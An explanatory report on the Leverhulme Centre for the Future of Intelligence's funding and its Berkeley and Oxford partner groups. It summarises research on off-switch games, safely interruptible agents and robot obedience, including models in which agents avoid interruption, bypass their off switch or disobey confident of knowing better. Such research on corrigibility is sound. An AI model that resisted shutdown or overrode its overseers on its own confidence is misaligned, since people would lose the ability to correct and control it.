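# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley

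## The 2015 award and how it reached three other universities

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies artificial intelligence and its effects on people and societies. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, awarded Cambridge up to £10 million over ten years to set up the centre. It opened in October 2016. Cambridge held the grant and served as the hub, and three other universities had partner groups, which CFI calls spokes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the one at Oxford, where he already ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and robotics, led the one at Imperial College London, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell led the one at the University of California, Berkeley.

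Two of these leaders also ran institutes with other backers. Bostrom's dated from 2005, and Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016, two months before CFI opened. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the largest funder of both institutes. An AI safety paper from Oxford or Berkeley may therefore have depended heavily on the Leverhulme money or not at all, and it takes some research to tell which.

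### The Trust and its competition

The Trust began with the will of the first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925. He left part of his shares in the soap company Lever Brothers on trust, with the income to go to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education. Those shares later became Unilever shares, which still made up about half of the Trust's £4.3 billion of investments at the end of 2024, according to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024*. The Trust made 661 grants that year, worth about £120 million. It does not fund medical research, but otherwise it lets applicants choose their topics. It had asked for bold proposals on almost any subject, so the idea of a centre on AI came from Cambridge.

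The Leverhulme Trust announced the competition on 10 December 2014. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), each centre could receive up to £10 million over ten years for original and "disruptive" work that draws on several disciplines and might change how people understand a topic important to society. Each UK university could make one bid as the principal applicant.

That last condition created a good deal of work inside universities. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research officer, describes ten groups writing proposals, a panel from across the faculties choosing one, and nine rejection letters. The officer found the Trust's guidelines "somewhat scant". One applicant asked whether the Trust would expect a hub with spokes, which suggests that bidders in the first round had to work out for themselves how to involve partners. The limit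 applied only to the lead applicant, so Oxford and Imperial could join Cambridge's bid and still lead bids of their own.

The Oxford Law Faculty's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* records the Trust's detailed rules for the next round. A centre could have one site or a hub with spokes, and its partners could include universities outside the UK. At least 75% of the money had to go on research staff, which included research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing professors' teaching. The rest had to cover travel, equipment and technical help. The Trust would review each grant partway through and would not normally follow it with another centre grant.

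Some of the 2018 rules probably applied to the 2015 award too. The ban on paying overheads, for instance, is a general limit on what the Trust may fund, so CFI's host universities most likely had to find offices and support staff themselves. It is unclear whether CFI had to pass a review halfway through its ten years. The Leverhulme Trust made no mention of one in January 2015, but its notice was only a few paragraphs long and referred applicants to a website for the details.

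Four bids won, and the Leverhulme Trust (2016) listed them in its next January newsletter:

| Centre | University | Director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | Huw Price |
| Forensic Science | Dundee | Sue Black |
| Functional Materials Design | Liverpool | Andrew Cooper |
| Climate Change Mitigation | Sheffield | David Beerling |

CFI looks like the exception among the four centres, because its director was a philosopher while the other three had their roots in the natural sciences. The Trust seems to have noticed a similar tilt towards the sciences among the bids. In the 2018 call, it said that many first-round proposals mixed disciplines but came mainly from a physical or life science point of view, and that it hoped for more from the humanities and social sciences.

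### The bid and its promises

The Cambridge proposal grew out of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as disease, climate change, war and new technology. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, developed the bid. Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, was to direct the new centre. His deputy was to be Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities also had a large part in the bid. In a press release reproduced in the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *The future of intelligence*, Price gave it much of the credit for bringing four universities together.

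Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), a notice CSER published that day, describes CFI as a stand-alone centre that would work closely with CSER. CSER's work on AI was about catastrophe and superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. CFI would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but also study nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about what kinds of intelligence there can be.

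The most concrete promises are in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), a post for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had begun funding AI safety research that year. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral positions across several disciplines at Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial "and elsewhere", but gave no number for any one site. An executive director would start first, in October 2016, and the research positions would most likely begin in April 2017. Anything a spoke published in 2016 therefore needs a closer look before anyone credits it to a Leverhulme-funded postdoc.

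The same announcement mentions another joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge, the Strategic AI Research Centre, whose funding is easily confused with the Leverhulme award. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who were both involved in the Leverhulme centre, were already leading this one, and it worked on much the same subject. The Future of Life Institute paid for it out of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk had financed.

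### Projects that crossed universities

CFI organised most of its work as projects. There were ten when Price described them to fellow philosophers of science in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Each project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoc. Most also had people at more than one of the universities, or an outside partner.

The technical projects included work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, and on making machine learning systems fair and their decisions understandable to the people affected. Projects on AI and democracy, and on the stories people tell about AI, belonged to the social sciences and humanities. Several others fell between science and philosophy.

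Price also saw the projects as the "root structure" of a new research community, a way to reach good people in other fields and interest them in AI. If that worked, some of the grant's results would be contacts and career changes, which leave less of a record than papers.

This way of working also makes the spokes less distinct. A professor at one university could help direct a postdoc at another, and the resulting paper would list both universities. The Animal-AI project, which used tests from research on animal minds, joined people at Imperial and Cambridge in this way. It makes little sense to credit such a result to only one of the two universities, though one can still ask who did the work and which grant paid them.

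### What is public about the money

The Trust committed "up to" £10 million. Cambridge announced a £10 million grant, and Price later used the same round figure, but these statements don't show how much the Trust actually paid over the decade. There seems to be no public breakdown of the full sum among the four universities, or any public yearly account of what Cambridge passed on to its partners.

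The Leverhulme Trust's accounts can show that it made a large commitment, but not where the money went afterwards. The Trust reports its grants by scheme and appears to enter the whole of a centre grant in the year of the award. Its entries for Research Centres in 2023 and 2024 are both nil, although CFI was still within its ten years. On that basis, the cost of CFI would fall in 2015, within the roughly £110 million that the Trust gave out that year. Four centres at the maximum come to £40 million, more than half of the £70 million that the board awarded at its last meeting of 2015. More detail probably exists in private, since the Trust requires its grant holders to report every year and again at the end.

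The clearest public figure for a partner is Berkeley's $1.5 million, about a tenth of the award at the exchange rate Ó hÉigeartaigh used. Tripling it would not give a reliable estimate of the three partners' combined share, because a spoke's cost depends on how many postdocs it employs and for how long, and prices differ between Berkeley and London.

If the 2018 rule that at least 75% of a grant must go on staff also applied in the first round, at least £7.5 million of a full £10 million grant was spent on people. The best substitute for the missing accounts would then be a list of the posts the grant funded, showing who held each one, at which university and for how long.

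### The end of the ten years

The ten-year term, counted from the opening, ended in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that CFI's founders would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. By the 2018 round, the Trust was telling applicants that continuing a centre after its award ended would depend on its university's initiative.

CFI has so far outlasted the 2015 award, but its current funding is less clear. The University of Cambridge asks for donations from individuals and partnerships with philanthropists and companies on its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, which names no successor grant. The Trust may have granted an extension, for example to let CFI spend its remaining money, but no clear public information confirms or rules this out.

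The Trust has continued to fund new centres. In March 2025 it chose three through a new competition, including one on how human life and AI interact. The next competition opens in February 2027, with outline bids due that June, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*. Glasgow may again lead only one bid, so the old rule still applies. Cambridge could presumably enter too, with a new idea.

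In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought together CFI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and CSER, the centre that had developed the bid for CFI. Stephen Cave was the institute's director at the launch, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). He is now co-director of the institute and academic director of CFI. CFI's executive director is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The university announced her appointment in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

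The partnership has shrunk from three partner groups to two. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's staff list includes one lead at Berkeley and two co-leads at Imperial, but none at Oxford, where FHI closed in April 2024. These titles show that the remaining links still exist, but not whether any funding continues.

### How to link a result to the grant

With no full accounts to go by, the connection between the grant and a particular piece of research has to rest on other evidence. Four kinds are available, and they differ a lot in strength. From strongest to weakest:

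1. A statement by the funder or the recipient that the grant paid for a given group, post or project. The people who sent or received the money are in the best position to know. Their statements tend to be about a job or a programme, however, and it can take a further step to get from there to a particular paper.

2. A funding acknowledgement, the note in a paper that names the grants behind it. The Leverhulme Trust makes this a formal requirement for journal articles and books, so a paper without one is less likely to be the grant's work (authors do forget). When a paper has several authors and several funders, the note often leaves out who paid for whom.

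3. A CFI project page that lists the work, or an author who gives CFI as an affiliation. Either one shows that CFI regarded the research or the person as its own. Neither shows a salary. CFI has dozens of associate fellows around the world, and the title means that they collaborate with the centre.

4. Overlap of people, where someone connected with a spoke wrote the paper and nothing else ties it to CFI. This is a reason to go and look for better evidence. On its own it would credit the Leverhulme Trust with the work of the Strategic AI Research Centre, which the Future of Life Institute paid for.

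## Berkeley: machines that are uncertain about what people want

Stuart Russell's share of the Leverhulme award was about $1.5 million over ten years, and it was soon a minor part of his funding. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, also lists the funding Russell already had for his own and his students' research. In the table below, DARPA is the US Defense Department's research agency.

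| Source | Amount | Term | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | about $1.1 million |
| Leverhulme Trust | about $1.5 million | 10 years | about $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | about $340,000 | not given | |
| DARPA | about $280,000 | not given | |

Open Philanthropy was therefore paying more than seven times as much per year as Leverhulme. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million annually in later years. The Leverhulme money would have covered at most a tenth of the first year's spending.

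Open Philanthropy also understood that Russell had committed most of his existing money, or soon would, and that he would not announce a centre without substantial further funding. If that is right, Leverhulme did not found CHAI and probably could not have. A funder explaining its own grant has some reason to think the grant decisive, but Berkeley staff reviewed the page before it was published. Conn's (2016) launch notice for the Future of Life Institute, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, also supports this account, since it lists that institute and DARPA as the additional funders and omits Leverhulme. The Leverhulme award did come first, by eight months.

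Within CFI, Berkeley's work belonged to the Value Alignment project, which CHAI and FHI led together. According to CFI, Oxford's part included work on agents that do not resist interruption, and Russell's team was to develop new theory and experiments. The project description does not list the postdocs or students on the grant. One name, Paria Rashidinejad, appears in the acknowledgements of Berkeley papers from 2021, but her papers are not closely related to the idea that made the Berkeley group known.

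### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Most AI research takes the objective as given. A designer writes down a reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. But people are bad at specifying objectives. Russell's textbook gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it keeps dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine work out the reward by watching what a person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot watching someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself, rather than learn that the person wants it. The second is that the technique treats the person as an expert who acts as if no robot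 were there. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would instead explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

Their remedy is a game with two players, a person and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ (theta) that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning about θ and the person gains by teaching it.

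In one example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she chose as an expert acting alone would, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer that she likes staples a good deal and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

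Making one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is, while making two paperclips followed by 90 more is worth 92θ. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert ignoring the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. Demonstrations designed to teach outperformed expert demonstrations on every measure. An algorithm played the part of the person, so the experiment is evidence of how people ought to teach such a robot, but little evidence of how they actually teach.

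Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. In this one only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could prove that it reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its own belief about θ. The reduction assumes that both players can follow a plan agreed in advance, which they acknowledged is infeasible in reality. Two follow-ups from Berkeley loosened the assumptions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) used empirically supported models of human reasoning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be fully rational.

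### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal takes that reason away. In their model the robot is considering a single action, worth U to the person. She knows U and the robot does not. It has three options:

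- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, leaving her to allow it or press the switch. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is close to a familiar result in decision theory, that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. Here, the robot learns from her choice whether U is positive.

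Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the supervisor allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 8p = 6 − 14p. This is better than switching off as long as p is below 3/7, about 43%. With this much uncertainty about U, the robot should defer even to quite an unreliable supervisor.

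The tolerance shrinks as the robot grows more confident that the action is good:

| Chance of +10 (otherwise −20) | Acting | Waiting | Waiting is best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14p | p is below 3/7 (43%) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11p | p is below 2/11 (18%) |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10p | never (it ties at p = 0) |

In the last row, the robot has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of U should wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

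Their own treatment of human error is more realistic than a flat p. The person's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

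The same paper shows that a robot does less for its owner if its designers try to make it more deferential by giving it more doubt than the evidence warrants. The loss gets steeper as the number of actions the robot can choose from increases.

### Fallible people and mistaken robots

The Berkeley group themselves raised the obvious objection, which is that people make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not.

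*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Russell, took the argument further and defended some disobedience. In the paper's model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate her preferences. It then does whatever looks best on that estimate, even if she ordered something else. If the robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she makes mistakes, but it can only do better by sometimes disobeying. In the simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

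This reply is slightly uncomfortable because, in this framework, the robot defers to a fallible person only while it still has enough to learn from her. After that, her order no longer stops it from doing anything it is confident about. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but the second objection is that its model of human preferences may be wrong.

Milli and colleagues tested this by giving robots the wrong list of features that a person might care about. Robots whose list was too long obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than they would have by obeying blindly. When the list was too short, robots disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blind obedience would have. The researchers advised erring towards models with more features.

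They also proposed a way for a robot to check whether its model of a person's preferences is missing something. A robot that estimates preferences by picking those that make the orders so far most probable will nearly always follow the person's first order. So the robot obeys for ten rounds and, treating each order as if it were the first, works out whether it would have obeyed anyway. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something and it should go on obeying. In simulation, this improved results for robots whose models had missing features and did not harm the others' performance in the long run. But the simulated preferences were a simple weighted sum, and a gap in a model of real human values might be much harder to notice. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for the time being.

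Researchers elsewhere have tested how much the result depends on the details. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, covers any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates preferences from the person's signals. The paper proves that a robot facing a person of limited rationality must again be uncertain to leave its switch alone, but not that uncertainty is enough.

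### When the robot knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. But people worry about off switches mostly for very capable systems, which may well know more than the people in charge of them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption and reaches a different answer.

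Their main example is an assistant with some code that would delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

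If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. So even an assistant that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking her.

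She is also better off on average, so bypassing her is not necessarily a sign of bad goals. If she knows everything the assistant knows, or it can tell her all of it, then always deferring is optimal. Otherwise, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when she knows only the first digit of the version number, but asks less often when she knows the whole number.

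Garber and colleagues still assume that there is only one decision and that asking the person has no downside. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original results depend on the second assumption. In practice, asking at least takes up the person's time.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. For years they could solve only tiny ones, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house whose design only the player knows, out of more than 10^400 possible houses.

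A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. That helped a little, but they warned that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the player from building. Their solution separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search method adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

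Training required a simulated player, which the researchers based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working with this player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on model answers, built about 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from correction, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

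The experiment is evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants, but it had no off switch, so it did not test the argument about shutdown. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full training on human ratings, the usual last step for chatbots, which they thought would be hard to apply in Minecraft. They sketched a version for language models in which the assistant chats with a simulated user who has a hidden task, and a second model judges whether the task was completed. Such an assistant should have reason to ask clarifying questions and less to gain from only appearing to succeed.

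### What Leverhulme paid for at Berkeley

Neither founding paper credits Leverhulme. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning dates from June 2016, four months before CFI opened. *The Off-Switch Game* followed on 24 November, when CFI was a few weeks old and its research posts were still months away. It appears among the outputs on CFI's profile page for Stuart Russell, but that is only weak evidence that Leverhulme funded it. Both papers acknowledge CHAI, so if Russell put his Leverhulme money into CHAI's general budget, a little of it may have supported them indirectly.

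Rashidinejad's two papers are better evidence. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, acknowledges partial support for her from Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust. *MADE* (2021), by Zhang, Rashidinejad and four colleagues, acknowledges the same two funders and Intel. Neither paper mentions CFI, but it is fairly safe to infer a link to the Berkeley spoke because Russell co-wrote both and held the Leverhulme money. Other Berkeley papers may acknowledge the same funders.

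The first of them is about systems that must learn from a fixed set of records, such as hospital data, without experimenting. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a pessimistic rule that estimates the reward from each option, subtracts a larger margin for options with fewer records, and picks the option with the highest remaining score. With N records from near-experts, the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks like 1/N, instead of the usual 1/√N. Ignoring constants, 10,000 records would give a shortfall of one part in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred.

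*MADE* is for the opposite situation, where a system can experiment freely. It gives the system a bonus for visiting states that earlier versions rarely reached. It solved every task in a standard set of maze-like puzzles, using between a fifth and a half of the samples that the closest competing method needed.

Both are solid contributions to reinforcement learning, but neither involves a person whose wishes the machine has to discover. The funding acknowledgements across the main papers look like this:

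| Paper | Date | Funders named include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (cooperative game) | June 2016 | DARPA, CHAI, Future of Life Institute |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (off switch) | November 2016 | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute |
| Milli and colleagues | May 2017 | none |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | March 2021 | Open Philanthropy, Leverhulme Trust |
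| *MADE* | June 2021 | Open Philanthropy, Intel, Leverhulme Trust |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | April 2025 | Open Philanthropy, US National Science Foundation |

### CHAI since its launch

CHAI held its first annual workshop in May 2017 and hired its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) reported that CHAI had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students, with branches at Cornell and Michigan. Its researchers had published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Former members had taken jobs at places including DeepMind, MIT and Princeton. Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both founding papers, went to MIT. Russell wrote that CHAI was supported mainly by gifts from organisations and individuals.

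The largest known gift is a renewal of the 2016 grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, lists it as $11,955,246 over five years in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is about $2.4 million a year, or sixteen times the Leverhulme rate. The grant and the Leverhulme term both end in 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced either. Russell remains CFI's lead at Berkeley.

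## Oxford: agents that can be interrupted, and an institute that closed

FHI, the Centre's partner group at Oxford, was part of the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research at the university. Bostrom expected the Leverhulme money to let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research and strengthen its collaborations abroad, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). FHI grew from about 24 people at the end of 2016 to around 40 just before the pandemic, mostly with money from other funders.

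### An unknown share of a growing budget

Bostrom's share of the award is not public, unlike Russell's. In its annual review for 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote only that it had "won part of a grant" from the Leverhulme Trust for the new centre. FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year, but it is unclear whether that total includes the Leverhulme money. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), mentions the centre but gives no sum either.

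The best source on FHI's finances is *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) by Open Philanthropy, another funder. It reports that FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year in early 2017, most of it from academic grants, and lists the Leverhulme Trust among the current funders. If Oxford's share had equalled Berkeley's $1.5 million over ten years, it would have been about £100,000 a year, a tenth of FHI's revenue. This is only a rough guide, because the shares may have been quite different. Open Philanthropy may also have had an earlier grant in mind when it listed the Trust, since Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records that the Trust had supported an FHI project on population ethics.

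| Funder | Year | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2 million |
| Leverhulme Trust, through CFI | 2015 | part of £10 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.4 million |

Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, also breaks down FHI's income from 2005 to 2016: 60% from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without Leverhulme or the other two grants of 2015, so he must have left some income out or counted it only when it arrived.

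Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts the 2018 awards at up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg's figure is £13.3 million. That is about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's revenue in early 2017. Oxford's share of the Leverhulme award was a minor part of FHI's budget from then on, unless it was far larger than Berkeley's.

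### How interruptions distort learning

In its description of the joint Value Alignment project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits FHI with research on "interruptible" agents and on "active" agents, which must pay to see their rewards.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, addresses a problem in reinforcement learning in which an agent learns from human interruptions as if they were part of its task. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still prefers that it bring in boxes from outside.

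Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of FHI, changed where the interruption happens. In their scheme it is a temporary override of the agent's own behaviour, and no longer an event in its surroundings. Write π for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π_INT for what the operator makes it do instead, such as stopping. Then the agent actually follows

θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

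where I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption and θ is the probability that the override then takes effect.

A policy π is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, some sequence of θ rising to 1 lets π become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The two are compared from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. In other words, the agent can be interrupted any number of times and still end up acting as if it will never be interrupted again.

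An agent that maximises its reward, taking interruptions into account, can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example in which each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The agent can stay in the first state and get 0.9 per step, or take a route that gives 1 per step but passes through the second state, where the operator may force it to accept 0.

- Without interruptions, the route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8.
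- If the operator interrupts at least half the time in the second state, the route is worth less than 1.75. Staying is still worth 1.8.

The agent therefore stays out of the only place where anyone could interrupt it, which is a small-scale version of a robot avoiding its off switch.

Whether a learning method falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, they move that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. To calculate that later value, Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes.

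Suppose both algorithms start with correct estimates for the second state, 2 for the best action and 1 for the forced one. The agent takes the route, earns 1, and then the operator interrupts it. Q-learning computes 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa computes 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If this happens half the time, Sarsa's estimate for the route moves towards 1.75. Its estimate for staying one more step is 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9, so it begins to prefer staying.

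Orseau and Armstrong make a small repair in "Safe Sarsa", which updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whatever the operator forced the agent to do. They also show that a theoretical agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can have a weaker form of safe interruptibility. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser must resist shutdown.

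### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a button that sometimes fails, because an agent that is always stopped at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it. θ, the probability that a press works, therefore has to start below 1. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the failure rate after t steps is a constant divided by log t. With the constant at 1, the highest value they allow, about one press in seven still fails after 1,000 steps and one in fourteen after a million. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

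They also assume that the reward function is correct, although an incorrect one is a common reason for wanting a button. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient techniques developers now use to train language models. The result also doesn't cover planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2am every night, which a useful robot should prepare for. And an agent that ignores its button has no incentive to keep it working, whereas the more ambitious Berkeley off-switch game gives the robot an incentive to preserve human oversight.

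Two later papers from the Swiss university EPFL tested the idea in harder settings. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) considers several agents learning at once. It gives realistic conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when each agent learns about everyone's actions jointly, and shows that these conditions are not sufficient when each learns on its own. Independent learners can still be made safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and drop the affected observations. This fix is slightly surprising because Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to create a bias too.

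In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier work assumed that the agent perceives its environment perfectly, and they add an adversary. A designer then has to trade the agent's chance of eventually behaving optimally against its chance of escaping a danger the adversary has set up.

### Paying to see the reward

The second line of work is about the cost of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides a free reward after every action, but somebody has to pay for a reward that comes from a person's judgement or a medical test. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) lets the agent decide when to observe its reward, at a fixed cost c each time. Every reward counts towards the agent's total, whether or not the agent observes it.

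A simple example shows the value of looking. An agent has 20 pulls left on a machine with two arms. Arm A gives an average reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds. Without looking, the agent has an expected total reward of 10 whatever it does, because it never learns which kind of arm B is.

Suppose the agent now pulls B once and gives up some reward to see the result. That pull yields 0.5 on average. If B yields 1, the agent stays with B and collects 19 more. If B yields 0, it switches to A and expects 9.5 more. Before subtracting the reward given up, the average total is 0.5 + (19 + 9.5)/2 = 14.75, so seeing the result is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than 4.75 for it.

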